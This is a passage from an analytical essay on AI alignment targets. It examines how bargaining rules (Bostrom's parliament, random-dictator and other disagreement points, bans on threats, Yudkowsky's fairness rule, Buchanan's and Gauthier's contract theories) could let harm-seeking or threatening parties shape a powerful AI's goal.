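Failure is worth 0.01 to a fanatic and about −9,999 to a heretic, so both prefer the lesser punishment to failure. The lesser punishment scores 0.999 on a scale where the heretic's worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. This is why Cederborg says that the negotiation rules treat the heretics as almost indifferent between the lesser punishment and the future they want.

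The example doesn't prove that the delegates would settle on the lesser punishment. Both sides would also prefer a 60% chance of that punishment and a 40% chance of the heretics' favourite future to failure. But every deal the fanatics accept must give them at least 0.01, and in this example only punishment gives them anything.

The fanatics' delegates gain this advantage without making threats. They plan to vote for what they want and change their votes when someone offers them a better prospect, so a rule against tactical threats would not remove the advantage.

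In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argues that the problem is easy to miss because the parliament was designed for moral theories. Someone unsure about ethics is unlikely to give any credence to a theory that calls for hurting another theory, although such a theory would dominate Bostrom's parliament too. But among billions of people, some will certainly want others hurt. Cederborg says nobody noticed the flaw for over a decade. Bostrom proposed the parliament in 2009, and the Arbital entry that applied it to CEV dates from 2016.

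### The numbers in Yudkowsky's note

Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's argument in his 2023 note on Arbital. He added that the problem depends on what he calls negative skew, meaning that a given amount of resources can worsen people's lives much more than it can improve them. In his example, 1% of people would create hell for everyone else. Hell is worth −100 to each of the others, the best future is worth +1, and a future with nothing at all is worth 0.

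These numbers compare outcomes for the same person, so they don't require a common scale between people. A value of −100 means that someone would accept a gamble between the best future and hell only if the chance of hell were below 1 in 101. Under the random-dictator baseline it is 1 in 100, and failure is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to the other 99%. If the harm-seekers instead took all the resources and hurt nobody, the others would get 0, which is slightly better. They would therefore rather concede everything than let the talks fail.

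Yudkowsky concludes that the 1% could "steal the entire future". He adds that anyone who cannot reliably see this problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### How much the others would concede

The note shows that the others would accept a take-it-or-leave-it demand for everything. In a bargain, though, the two sides would normally share the gains from avoiding failure. The author's own calculation below estimates how much the harm-seekers would get.

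Suppose a harm-seeking bloc with 1% of the population bargains with everyone else over how to divide all resources. Each side values its resources linearly, so a share *s* is worth *s*. The harmful outcome is worth 1 to the harm-seekers, the same as owning everything, and −H to the others. (The harm-seekers must prefer it very slightly, or one who won the lottery might just keep the resources.)

Failure is worth 0.01 to the harm-seekers and 0.99 − 0.01H to the others. If the harm-seekers get a share *s*, they gain *s* − 0.01 and the others gain 0.01 + 0.01H − *s*. The two gains add up to 0.01H. A Nash solution between two blocs divides this equally, so the harm-seekers' share is

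*s* = 0.01 + 0.005H.

This gives the 1% and the 99% equal weight in dividing the gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a weighted version of the Nash solution for moral theories, in which each party's gain is raised to the power of its weight before the gains are multiplied. If we weight the blocs by population, the harm-seekers get only 1% of the surplus, and their share is

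*s* = 0.01 + 0.0001H.

| H | Value of failure to the others | Harm-seekers' share, equal blocs | Harm-seekers' share, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 6% | 1.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 51% | 2% |
| 198 | −0.99 | 100% | 3% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 100% | 11% |
| 9,900 | −98.01 | 100% | 100% |

The weighted version better fits a parliament with one delegate per person. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that it gives the same result whether we count a group as one large party or as many small parties with identical preferences. With it, the harm-seekers double their share from 1% to 2% at H = 100. Yudkowsky is right about what the others would accept, but a population-weighted Nash bargain would give the harm-seekers far less than the entire future.

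The harm-seekers still gain more as H rises, which supports Cederborg's claim that people get more power the more harm they want to do. Nobody knows how large H could be if a powerful AI set out to hurt people. The result also depends on assuming linear utility. If the others valued their resources by the square root of their share, they would lose less utility at first by giving some up, and the harm-seekers would get 67% with equal blocs or 3% with weighting at H = 100.

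H measures how badly the victims would suffer, not how strongly the harm-seekers feel. The harm-seekers in this calculation barely prefer the harmful outcome to owning everything, but they still benefit from the others' fear of it. If they hated the victims more, so that the harmful outcome was worth *v* to them instead of 1, failure would be worth 0.01*v*. Once *v* exceeded 100, they would prefer failure to getting all the resources. Any agreement would then have to include some of the harm or some chance of it, under this or any other bargaining rule that gives each party at least its failure payoff. Cederborg's fanatics, who care only about punishment, are an extreme case.

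### Could extrapolation remove the hatred?

One reply is that people who want others harmed would stop wanting this if they knew and understood more. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred would give up his wish to kill once he saw that it came from hatred. In Arbital's, someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.

In both examples, the person is mistaken about the consequences or about their own motives. Cederborg's fanatics need not make either mistake. They think punishment is right in itself, and they might still think so after learning every relevant fact. In a comment on the post *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg notes that the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture has reappeared throughout history, often among people who were sincerely trying to do good.

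Extrapolation could still help a great deal without changing everyone. If it reduced the harm-seekers from 1% of the population to 0.01%, their weighted share at H = 100 would be only slightly above 0.01%. They would take everything only if H reached about 100 million, or about 20,000 with equal blocs. Whether that is safe depends on how much harm the remaining harm-seekers want and how much the AI could do.

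A designer could also adjust the extrapolation until no hatred remained, but the designer would then be deciding which moral views survive reflection. CEV was meant to leave that decision to the people being extrapolated.

### Could delegates vote only for changes that harm nobody?

The AI safety researcher davidad suggests keeping the random dictator but letting whoever wins the draw choose only among Pareto improvements, which make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If we measure improvements against a world without the AI, a fanatic who won could not choose to torture the heretics, since that would make them worse off. The heretics would then have no reason to offer concessions to avoid torture.

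Cederborg objects that, among billions of people, anything a powerful AI did would make someone worse off, and so would doing nothing, so the delegates would have no options to vote on. Two people are enough to cause this problem. If one would rather have no AI than an AI that leaves a heretic unpunished, and the other is the heretic, who would rather have no AI than be punished, then one of them would object to every possible AI, because each AI either punishes the heretic or doesn't.

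The objection depends on the fanatic refusing any compensation. Suppose instead that a spiteful person loses one unit of utility for every unit that any of nine other people gains. If each of the nine gets one unit and the spiteful person gets ten, all ten people end up one unit better off. A powerful AI might be able to create enough wealth for many such deals. But these deals would still reward spite, since the spiteful person gets 10 of the 19 units.

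Unless extrapolation changes people a great deal, at least one person in a population of billions would probably refuse every offer, though Cederborg doesn't prove this. The designer would then need another rule for what the AI does when no option is permitted.

### What happens without the lottery?

The designer could also remove the imagined lottery and tell the delegates that the option with the most votes will win. A 1% bloc would then have little bargaining power against a united majority. But a majority would have no reason to compromise, which is the problem the lottery was meant to solve.

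Cederborg illustrates this with the Condorcet criterion, a standard condition in voting theory which requires that an option win if it would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Their preferred option beats every alternative, so any AI that satisfies the criterion would carry it out, even though the majority only mildly wants it.

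In ordinary politics, a majority with such a weak preference would not risk a civil war over it. Constitutions and courts also limit what an elected government can do. Cederborg argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could let the majority persecute the minority without losing or risking anything.

He says that under the lottery this majority would back down at once, because it could no longer be certain of winning. It would probably give up the persecution, but it could demand a lot in return. In the calculation above, a 51% bloc takes all the resources once H reaches about 2, with or without weighting. The minority would then get nothing, which is still much better than being hurt as much as possible.

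### Control over preferences about oneself

Cederborg proposes a different change, which he explains using the example of an ordinary person called Steve. The AI should ignore anyone's preference about Steve unless that preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of the AI considering it. The same rule applies to everyone whose wishes the AI considers. The AI would then ignore a fanatic's wish to see Steve punished, and Steve's delegate would have no reason to make concessions to avoid that punishment.

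Cederborg presents this as a large family of possible designs. The AI would have to decide which preferences are about Steve. A wish to see him tortured is clearly about him, but a wish to build a temple on the land where he lives might be about the temple, Steve or both. People could also disagree about what counts as concern for his well-being, since some fanatics sincerely believe that punishment would save his soul.

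The rule would also fail to protect new minds if it covered only the people whose wishes the AI considers. Someone might want the AI to create new minds and make them suffer, without wanting to hurt anyone who already exists. The AI would count that wish because it is not about Steve, however much the suffering would distress him. If the person with this wish had a 1% chance of winning the lottery, Steve's delegate would again have a reason to make concessions.

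Cederborg concludes more broadly that any AI that does what a group wants is dangerous to the group's individual members, because each person has almost no influence over the part of the AI's goal that concerns them. The parliamentary case supports this only in part. It shows that a random-dictator baseline rewards people who want others harmed, and the majority example shows that removing the lottery can leave a minority unprotected. Neither example shows that a group decision would be dangerous with a different disagreement point, such as one that guarantees each person a minimum level of utility.

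## Whether simulated parties should be allowed to threaten

The designer of a simulated bargain writes its rules and so could forbid threats. But delegates must still be free to turn down a bad deal, because a delegate that has to accept every proposal isn't bargaining. The designer therefore needs a way to tell a threat from a refusal to trade, which philosophers have found hard to provide.

### Threats and offers

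Much of the modern debate about coercion starts from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified account of it, one person coerces another if he wants to keep her from doing something, tells her he will respond in a way that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it, and she believes him and holds back partly for that reason. On this view, which most later writers seem to share, coercion happens only if the target gives in. But in Nash's model, a threat moves the disagreement point as soon as a party declares it, so a ban in a simulated bargain has to apply to declaring threats rather than to coercion in this sense.

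Threats and offers have the same form. A robber will hurt a passer-by if and only if she keeps her money, and a salesman will provide a holiday if and only if the customer pays. We can tell them apart by comparing the outcome that the recipient likes less with a baseline, which here is what normally happens. People who keep their money normally come to no harm, so the robber is making a threat. The salesman is making an offer because people normally get no holiday if they don't pay, and if he refuses to lower his price, he leaves the customer where she was.

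Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his best-known example, an owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens and a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick thought that when the two baselines conflict, we should use the one the recipient prefers, which makes this proposal a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses a drug dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 but now demands a disagreeable task as well. His demand is a threat compared with what he usually does, but not compared with what he ought to do, which is to supply no drug at all.

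The same thing could happen in the river treaty. Suppose the river carries 100 units of water in a dry year, the upstream state has always let 40 through, and the downstream state has a right to 50. The upstream delegate proposes to release another 10 units if the downstream state pays for them, and otherwise to keep releasing 40. This is an offer if the baseline is past practice, but a threat to keep withholding 10 units if the baseline is what the downstream state is owed. If the upstream state had always released 60 and now wanted payment for anything above 50, its proposal would be a threat by the first baseline and an offer by the second. A supervisor whose only instruction was to block threats could not rule on either proposal.

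Other philosophers have suggested different baselines. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case, but then a power company makes a threat whenever it proposes to cut off customers who don't pay, since they would prefer free electricity. Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events because, as the course handout *Coercion* (2026) explains, a merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt's "subtraction baseline" is how the recipient would fare without the proposer's contribution. Customers would have no goods without the merchant, so his higher price is still an offer. But if the upstream state were absent, all 100 units would flow downstream, so on this baseline it would be making a threat even if it proposed to keep only its own half.

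Alan Wertheimer's influential account uses a moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, and the threat coerces her if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. This handles the slave case well but is awkward for a simulated bargain, because a supervisor using the test would already need to know what a fair share is, which the treaty's delegates are there to work out. David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* raises a related worry about moral baselines in general. People who argue about whether capitalism coerces workers usually think they are arguing about freedom, not just about whether the system is morally acceptable.

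The designer can avoid this circularity by choosing a baseline and forbidding any commitment that would leave another party below it. The ban then has a definite meaning, but the choice of baseline already decides much about who gains.

### What the delegates may do

A delegate with full strategic freedom may make any commitment that the simulation can represent. In the 2010 discussion of his scheme, Dai credited Yudkowsky with the early objection that such a delegate could threaten to adopt an extremely negative policy to gain leverage over the others. Unlike Cederborg's fanatics, this delegate would not want the policy for its own sake.

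Suppose that in Bostrom's parliament, controlling the whole future is worth 1 to each side and controlling none of it is worth 0. A party with 10% of the delegates announces that, unless it gets concessions, its delegates will all vote for a catastrophe worth −100 to everyone else and 0 to itself. Because the delegates believe that a lottery weighted by votes decides the outcome, the announcement lowers the others' expected payoff if bargaining fails from 0.9 to −9.1, but lowers the threatener's only from 0.1 to 0. The others would now hand over the whole future to avoid a breakdown.

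As a remedy, Dai suggested adjusting each delegate's utility function so that nothing counts as worse than the status quo, the equal lottery over everyone's favourite worlds. A threatened catastrophe would then look no worse than ordinary failure, but the delegate would also stop caring about real catastrophes. Suppose a delegate values the status quo at 0.5 and is offered a deal with a 60% chance of 1 and a 40% chance of catastrophe. After the adjustment, the delegate values the deal at 0.8 and accepts it. The remedy also doesn't help against harm-seeking parties, since their favourite worlds are already part of the lottery.

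A designer could instead restrict how delegates deal with each other. Another participant in Dai's discussion proposed virtual agents with no physical powers, which would negotiate through a safe interface while a supervising AI stopped them from fooling each other or gaming the system. Dai replied that he had meant something like this. This setup would prevent a war between the AIs during the talks, but a delegate could still threaten to vote for a catastrophe. The supervising AI would have to refuse to pass on or enforce that kind of commitment, so it would need a baseline for telling which commitments are threats.

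*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the online forum LessWrong, considered a more drastic restriction. One participant doubted that the creative and unexpected moves of very intelligent delegates would bring the parliament's decisions any closer to the right answer. The designer could replace these delegates with ones that follow a fixed algorithm for accepting deals, or drop delegates altogether and use a procedure that only loosely resembles a parliament. The Nash solution with a fixed disagreement point would be one such procedure, because a computer can find the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over that point without any negotiation.

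A fixed algorithm can rule out all threats, but it may also rule out useful trades. Newberry and Ord observe that two existing approaches to moral uncertainty correspond to parliaments whose delegates vote honestly and make no deals. In one, delegates approve every option they find permissible, and in the other, they score the options and the highest total wins. With approval voting, a small group cannot concede minor issues to win the one it cares about most. Scoring requires a common scale. An algorithm also gives the parties a reason to misreport the values that go into it.

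The last approach is to idealise the delegates so that they bargain in good faith. Bostrom wrote that he and Ord wanted to stipulate that delegates would not engage in "blackmail etc.", but that they had not fully specified this. Newberry and Ord later described things delegates might do before a vote, such as trading votes, introducing new options and agreeing on compromises. Even these could serve as threats, since a delegate could introduce a terrible option and then offer not to vote for it in exchange for concessions.

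A rule could exclude this by letting delegates offer to change only the votes they would have cast if no deals were possible. A delegate could then trade away its opposition to a bill only if that opposition was sincere, rather than adopted for leverage. The baseline here is the lottery without any trade, which one participant in the 2014 discussion considered a fairly natural disagreement point. The supervisor can apply the rule because it can see the simulated delegates' real preferences. The rule would stop the 10% party in the example above, but not Cederborg's fanatics, who sincerely want the catastrophe they vote for. It matters most under the imagined lottery, because under majority voting the others could usually ignore a single delegate who threatened to vote against something important.

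Rules against particular moves can be hard to write. Participants in two workshops in Boston studied a parliament that controls an AI and is about to build a more powerful successor. Some factions could vote for a successor that represents only themselves. None of the voting systems the participants tried reliably prevented this, and a special rule about successors would need a definition without loopholes. One reply suggested that the delegates could agree, before they knew which proposals would come up, never to support any of this kind. But a faction that expected an early chance to lock out its opponents might refuse.

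### Fidelity and consent

A delegate that never threatens may misrepresent the person it stands for. Someone who believes that workers should be willing to strike, or that aggressors should expect punishment, might not recognise an agreement that leaves these out as their own. Accurate representation matters especially for the river treaty, because the people who signed it knew what each state could do to the other. If "fair share" means what they would have agreed on, a simulation that removes this knowledge changes what the phrase means.

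The argument for allowing threats is weaker when a bargain defines an AI's goal. CEV extrapolates people toward who they wish they were, and many people who would use threats wish they didn't have to. Two evenly matched parties both lose from mutual threats if talks sometimes fail, so they might both welcome a ban. A party with a much better threat than its opponent would have a reason to object.

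Such a party may also be able to stop the project, so the project may need its consent. If a state could secure 60 of 100 units by staying out, and a bargain without threats would give it 50, it has no reason to join. The tradition in political philosophy that goes back to Thomas Hobbes treats justice as rules that leave everyone better off than they would be without them. Matravers, in *Political Theory and the Criminal Law*, notes that this tradition allows and even commends carrying natural inequalities into just outcomes, though David Gauthier's version has a proviso against gaining by making others worse off.

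But consent doesn't require the designer to permit every threat. The state in this example would join for slightly more than 60, so its outside option can limit the possible agreements without being part of the disagreement point. The designer also doesn't have to let the state's delegate invent new threats, since the state's real power is no reason to make it more dangerous in the bargain than it is in reality.

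### Threat advantage

John Rawls thought that fair principles for a society could not rest on bargaining strength. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes his remark that "To persons according to their threat advantage" is not the basis of political justice. Rawls argued that a fair agreement between free and equal persons must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time, because accidents of the past should not affect principles for regulating society in the future.

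This reasoning fits an AI's goal well, since the goal might shape more of the future than any constitution. It fits the river treaty less well, because states can knowingly sign a treaty from unequal positions. The reasoning also applies to more than threats, since Rawls mentions political power, wealth and native endowments together with threat advantage. A designer who followed him would have to stop a rich party from getting more because its wealth lets it wait longer.

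A follower of Hobbes could reply that Rawls assumes what is in dispute. Many accepted institutions, including wage bargaining, let people gain from a strong position, and powerful parties may not benefit from cooperation unless their strength counts. Rawls gives people who already regard each other as free and equal a good reason to exclude threats, but his remark alone doesn't explain why a powerful party should regard the others that way.

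Another objection to threats is that they make the result a poor guide to what anyone values. In the earlier division of 100 units, A gets 50 without threats and 70 if it can make B lose 60 by giving up 20 itself. A's share rises even though both parties value the units as before. An AI that adopted the result as its goal would treat A's ability to do harm as if it were evidence about what to pursue.

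As Dai recognised, parties may have less bargaining power if their values make them easy to threaten. Anyone who can create suffering has leverage over a person who cares about suffering everywhere, but much less over someone who cares only about their own garden. A bargain with threats would therefore tend to have the perverse effect of giving less influence to people with wide concern for others.

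This objection has limits, because even without threats, the result of any bargain depends on the disagreement point as well as the parties' values. When those values really conflict, there may be no right answer independent of the bargain. Banning threats removes one influence that nobody would offer as a reason for the AI's goal, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining influences are good.

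### Whether ideal reasoners would threaten

A ban might be unnecessary if well-informed delegates would never threaten. A threat can benefit the threatener only if the target might give in. A threatener who knows that the target will refuse can expect to gain nothing and to lose something by carrying out the threat. Delegates who can read each other's programs might therefore all adopt a policy of refusing threats and never receive any.

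Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* applies a similar policy to unfair deals. In its example, two players face four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and get 12 points each if they always cooperate or 8 each if they never do. The first player offers a deal in which it defects once and the second always cooperates, which would give the first 14 points and the second 9. The second would gain a point by accepting, but Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse, because players who can predict that it will accept would never offer it anything better. His principle is to accept less than a fair result only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair result, which also rules out giving in to blackmail.

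Always refusing wastes a lot when the other side won't back down. In a later work of fiction, Yudkowsky described a rule that wastes less by accepting some unfair demands at random. Suppose B thinks 50 units each is fair, and A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand for *x* units, where *x* is more than 50. B accepts with a probability just under 50/*x*. A's expected payoff is then just under 50, so A would have done better to make the fair offer.

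| A demands | B accepts with probability just under | A expects about | B expects about | Expected waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5/6 (83%) | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| 75 | 2/3 (67%) | 50 | 17 | 33 |
| 90 | 5/9 (56%) | 50 | 6 | 44 |

If B always refused, it would get nothing in every row and all 100 units would be wasted. B could also deter unfair demands by accepting with a probability equal to the share it would receive, so a demand for 60 would succeed 40% of the time. That would waste 60 units on average, when wasting 17 is enough to deter the demand.

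The same reasoning covers threats. If a refusal leaves A with *r*, and A's fair share is *F*, then B should accept a demand for *x* with a probability just below

(*F* − *r*)/(*x* − *r*).

Suppose A demands 70 and threatens to lose 20 in order to make B lose 60 if B refuses. B accepts with a probability just under 7/9. On average, A gets about 50 and B gets about 10, including the cases where A carries out the threat.

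B gets 30 by always giving in and 50 if A makes no threat, so the rule helps only if it deters A. B does better with the rule than by always giving in if the rule deters A more than half the time. Flat refusal would have to deter A about 82% of the time, because B ends up at −60 whenever it fails.

The formula also shows that refusal cannot work if carrying out the harm is worth at least *F* to A, because no probability of acceptance by B would then make the fair offer more attractive to A. This happens when A wants the harm for its own sake more than it wants a fair share. Some of the rule's defenders would not call this a threat, because A is only announcing what it would prefer to do anyway. They say the same of a bank that repossesses houses when borrowers stop paying. A borrower who refused to pay on principle would lose the house without changing the bank's behaviour.

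### When the parties disagree about fairness

A may demand 60 because it sincerely believes that 60 is fair. B's rule treats this like an attempt at exploitation, so the talks fail about one time in six. If A believes it deserves 80, they fail more than a third of the time. People who bargain often can absorb such losses, but a bargain that settles an AI's goal might happen only once.

B could revise its idea of fairness after repeated failures, but then A would gain by exaggerating what it considers fair. Yudkowsky's post suggests a gentler arrangement. Each party lists the deal it considers fair, followed by deals that are progressively worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). Unless one party's idea of fairness is very skewed, they should find a deal both can accept. Neither gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness, because the resulting deals are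 worse for it too.

One reader proposed giving each party exactly what the other thinks it deserves. In the prisoner's dilemma example, if the first player thinks (12, 12) is fair and the second thinks (11, 13) is, the result would be (11, 12). Both players would do better than under (10, 11), the compromise Yudkowsky had used as an illustration. But a player's opinion about fairness would affect only the other player's payoff, so a player could threaten to adopt a harsher opinion without reducing its own payoff. The reader agreed that this was a problem. Yudkowsky's version gives each party at least a small reason not to push the other's payoff down.

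All of these rules need a fair result to start from. Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" solution that supplied one. A designer could give every delegate the same definition of fairness, such as the Nash solution over a fixed disagreement point. The delegates would then have nothing to disagree about, but the designer could compute the answer without them. If the delegates keep their own definitions, some bargains will fail.

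This problem gets worse with more parties. *Cooperative Oracles* extends Yudkowsky's idea to games with any number of players by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. If ten parties must all approve a proposal and each independently accepts with probability 5/6, the proposal passes only about 16% of the time. The parties could avoid most of these rejections by basing their answers on one shared random draw, but they would first have to agree on how unfair the proposal was.

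### When commitments come first

A might bind itself to demand 60 before B has considered the bargain. If B only compares 40 with nothing, it accepts, and A gains by moving first. Yudkowsky's rule removes this advantage because B's answer depends on what A demands, not on when or how A demands it. A still expects slightly less than 50, even if it replaces itself with a machine that can only repeat the demand.

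But A can reason the same way and adopt a policy of threatening no matter what B does. Neither has an obvious advantage, as with two parties that predict each other perfectly. If each adopts its policy without waiting for the other, A carries out the threat.

Targets may have an advantage because they share an interest in refusing. Each refusal makes threats less attractive in general. But a threatener can try to look like something that refusals cannot influence, and it would profit if targets then gave way to it as sensible people do to a falling rock. Yudkowsky's rule gives clear results in simple games with known payoffs, but its defenders have not derived it from a general theory of rational choice.

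In a simulated bargain, the designer can ban threats by having the supervisor ignore commitments that delegates make before the talks, or by giving all delegates the same policy for answering unfair demands. Nobody has shown that ideal reasoners would behave this way, so the designer could not justify either step just by predicting that they would. But if ideal reasoners would never threaten, a ban changes nothing, and fidelity to their behaviour gives no reason to oppose it. If some of them would, the ban protects their targets. Uncertainty about whether they would threaten therefore favours a ban, as long as the designer can find a baseline that the parties will accept.

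## Failure outcomes that no party can choose

A delegate gains from a threat under the Nash solution because the threat moves the disagreement point. If the designer fixes that point before the delegates meet, their threats can't move it and so gain them nothing. The designer then has to decide where to set it. Social contract theorists face a similar choice, because each of their theories starts from an initial situation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to the "no agreement position" in bargaining theory.

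Fixing the disagreement point doesn't by itself protect anyone from harm-seeking parties. The random-dictator baseline is also fixed, yet it rewards them because its failure outcome includes their favourite world. We can compare the alternatives using the earlier numbers, where harm-seekers are 1% of the population and the harmful outcome is worth 1 to them and −100 to everyone else.

### Actual power and Gauthier's proviso

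The economist James Buchanan, in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), starts from what people can do to each other. *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek, 1994) describes Buchanan's simplest model, in which two people each receive a fixed amount of one scarce good. Each can spend effort on taking the other's share and defending their own. Buchanan calls the stable result the natural distribution, and the two bargain from there. According to Econlib, the first part of their contract is a "disarmament contract", in which everyone gives up predation.

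In the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan writes that a person's position depends on preferences, capacities and environment. He does not assume that people start as equals, because he thinks it would be arbitrary to treat any of these as the same for everyone.

Suppose A and B, the weaker side, each receive 10 units. A spends 2 units of effort and takes 4 from B, who spends 2 on defence, so A ends up with 12 and B with 4. Disarming would save the 4 units they spend on fighting. The Nash solution splits that saving equally, which gives A 14 and B 6. B in effect pays A 4 units to be left alone. Buchanan accepts payments like this. *Something Troubling in James Buchanan's Theory* (Lemieux, 2014) quotes him as writing that people may be unable to establish claims to goods "until and unless some unilateral transfers are made".

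David Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, rejects both the non-cooperative outcome and Harsanyi's threat point as starting points for bargaining. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives a game in which these two starting points lead to very different results. If the two players don't cooperate and each does what is best for itself, both get 3. But one of them could threaten an action that would leave it with 2 and the other with −3. Bargaining from the threat point gives the threatener 4.75 and its target 2.5, which is less than the target would get without cooperation. Bargaining from the non-cooperative outcome gives each player 4.

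Gauthier thinks even the non-cooperative outcome is unacceptable if people reached it by preying on each other. In his theory, nobody may bring an advantage to the bargain that they gained by making someone else worse off. He calls this condition the proviso, after John Locke's requirement that people who take land or goods from nature leave "enough, and as good" for others. Hardin (2009) explains in *Bargaining for Justice* that the parties then divide only the surplus, meaning what they produce together beyond what each could have produced alone.

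Under the proviso as Torek states it, I may not better my situation through interaction that worsens yours. I may worsen your situation if that is the only way to avoid worsening my own, but I must then keep your loss as small as possible. I worsen your situation if you end up worse off than you would have been without me, and I better mine if I end up better off than I would have been without you.

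Gauthier concludes that in Buchanan's world each person should keep what falls on them, so A and B would have 10 units each. The first of his two arguments against making B pay is that A's threat to go back to fighting is unreal, because a return to the natural distribution would benefit nobody. But in the example above, it would benefit A. If B stopped paying, A would get 12 units by fighting and 10 by leaving B alone.

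His other, stronger argument is that if people bargain from the results of predation, they have a reason to prey on each other before they bargain. Suppose A could spend one more unit of effort to take another 0.8 units from B. A would be 0.2 units worse off if the fighting continued, but the gap between their failure payoffs would widen by 0.6, so A's share of the final agreement would rise from 14 to 14.3. Similarly, if an AI computed the disagreement point from each state's real power on some future date, states would have an extra reason to arm before then.

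Gauthier also argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and depends on ideology, historical accident and differences in technology. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, quotes Gauthier's view that fair procedures give an impartial outcome only if they start from an impartial position. One practical advantage of Buchanan's approach is that powerful parties would have less reason to refuse it. He starts from the existing order as people enforce it and looks for changes that would improve nearly everyone's position. Critics reply that, by this logic, abolishing slavery required slaveowners' consent.

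But the proviso may not do what Gauthier wants. Torek points out that luck determines which person the good falls on. If B weren't there, B's share would land on the ground and A would find it. Taking it from B therefore leaves A no better off than A would have been in B's absence, so the proviso permits it. Gauthier gives the example of someone who dumps waste in a river and harms a neighbour downstream. This need not violate the proviso, because the polluter would do the same if the neighbour didn't exist. The proviso would therefore give little help to the downstream state in the river treaty. If the upstream state would draw 60 units of water whether or not anyone lived downstream, it isn't gaining through the interaction.

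In the simplest case, a fanatic enjoys hurting heretics. He could not do so in their absence, so he betters his own situation by worsening theirs, which the proviso forbids. A fanatic who is distressed that heretics exist and go unpunished is a harder case. He is worse off than he would be without them, so he could claim that he must punish them to avoid worsening his own position. A designer who used the proviso would have to rule out this kind of claim.

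Under Buchanan's approach, harm-seekers have the power they have in real life. A small group without weapons could do little damage, so the others would concede little to it. This protection would disappear if the designer counted what the group could do with control of the AI.

### Choosing a point by its results

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply bargaining theory to moral uncertainty. Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so they cannot ask what would really happen if negotiations failed. Instead, they consider several disagreement points and look for one that makes bargaining theory give sensible advice. A designer who sets the failure outcome of a simulated bargain is in much the same position.

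- The "anti-utopia point" gives each party the lowest utility it could get from any available option. No single outcome has to be that bad for everyone at once.
- A narrower version counts only options on the Pareto frontier, which are those that nobody could improve on for one party without making another worse off.
- The random-dictator point is the same lottery as in Bostrom and Ord's parliament.
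- An outside point, such as "doing nothing", does not depend on the utilities of the available options.

Their example of a charitable grant-maker shows a problem with the first option. The grant-maker, Abdullah, is unsure whether to count the welfare of all sentient creatures or only of humans, and he receives four applications.

| Application | Value if all species count | Value if only humans count |
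|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the rat experiments shouldn't affect Abdullah's choice among the other three applications, because they are worse than other options on both views. But they can affect it if he uses the anti-utopia point. Suppose he gives the two views equal weight. Without the rat proposal, the point is (10, 0) and the Nash solution is disease eradication, with a product of 5 × 9 = 45. The rat proposal moves the point to (−50, 0), which reduces the influence of the view that cares about rats. Disease eradication now scores 65 × 9 = 585 and cash scores 60 × 10 = 600, so the solution changes to cash.

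Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to count only options on the Pareto frontier. In a simulated bargain, this would exclude a catastrophe that a delegate proposes purely for leverage, because the delegate's own party gains nothing from it. But a harmful outcome would stay on the frontier if harm-seekers prefer it even slightly to owning everything, because any replacement would make them worse off.

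With population weights and the numbers from Yudkowsky's note, the harm-seekers' share of all resources would be as follows.

| Disagreement point | Value to harm-seekers | Value to the others | Harm-seekers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia, either version | 0 | −100 | 100% |
| Random dictator | 0.01 | −0.01 | 2% |
| Doing nothing, if both sides then get 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

The anti-utopia point is much worse than the random dictator here, because it assumes the harmful outcome is certain if talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a general condition for this kind of result. A theory with only 1% of the weight can get exactly what it wants if failure is far worse for the majority theory than either available option, while the minority theory has much less to lose. In the harm-seekers' case, the majority loses 1 unit by conceding everything. The minority takes everything if the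 majority would lose more than 99 further units from failure, and here it would lose 100.

"Doing nothing" gives the best result in the table, but in practice it would favour parties that are already well off. If A and B are dividing 100 units and would have 30 and 5 without the AI, the Nash solution gives A 62.5 and B 37.5. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no option uniquely compelling.

### If everyone dies

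In an online discussion in 2021, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a bargain among everyone alive when the AI starts, with the death of everyone as the disagreement point. She considers this disagreement point natural if the likely alternative to a well-designed AI is one that kills us all. Everyone would get an outcome at least as good as death. Kosoy hopes for much more, and imagines the AI building a private utopia for each person, as isolated from the others as that person wants.

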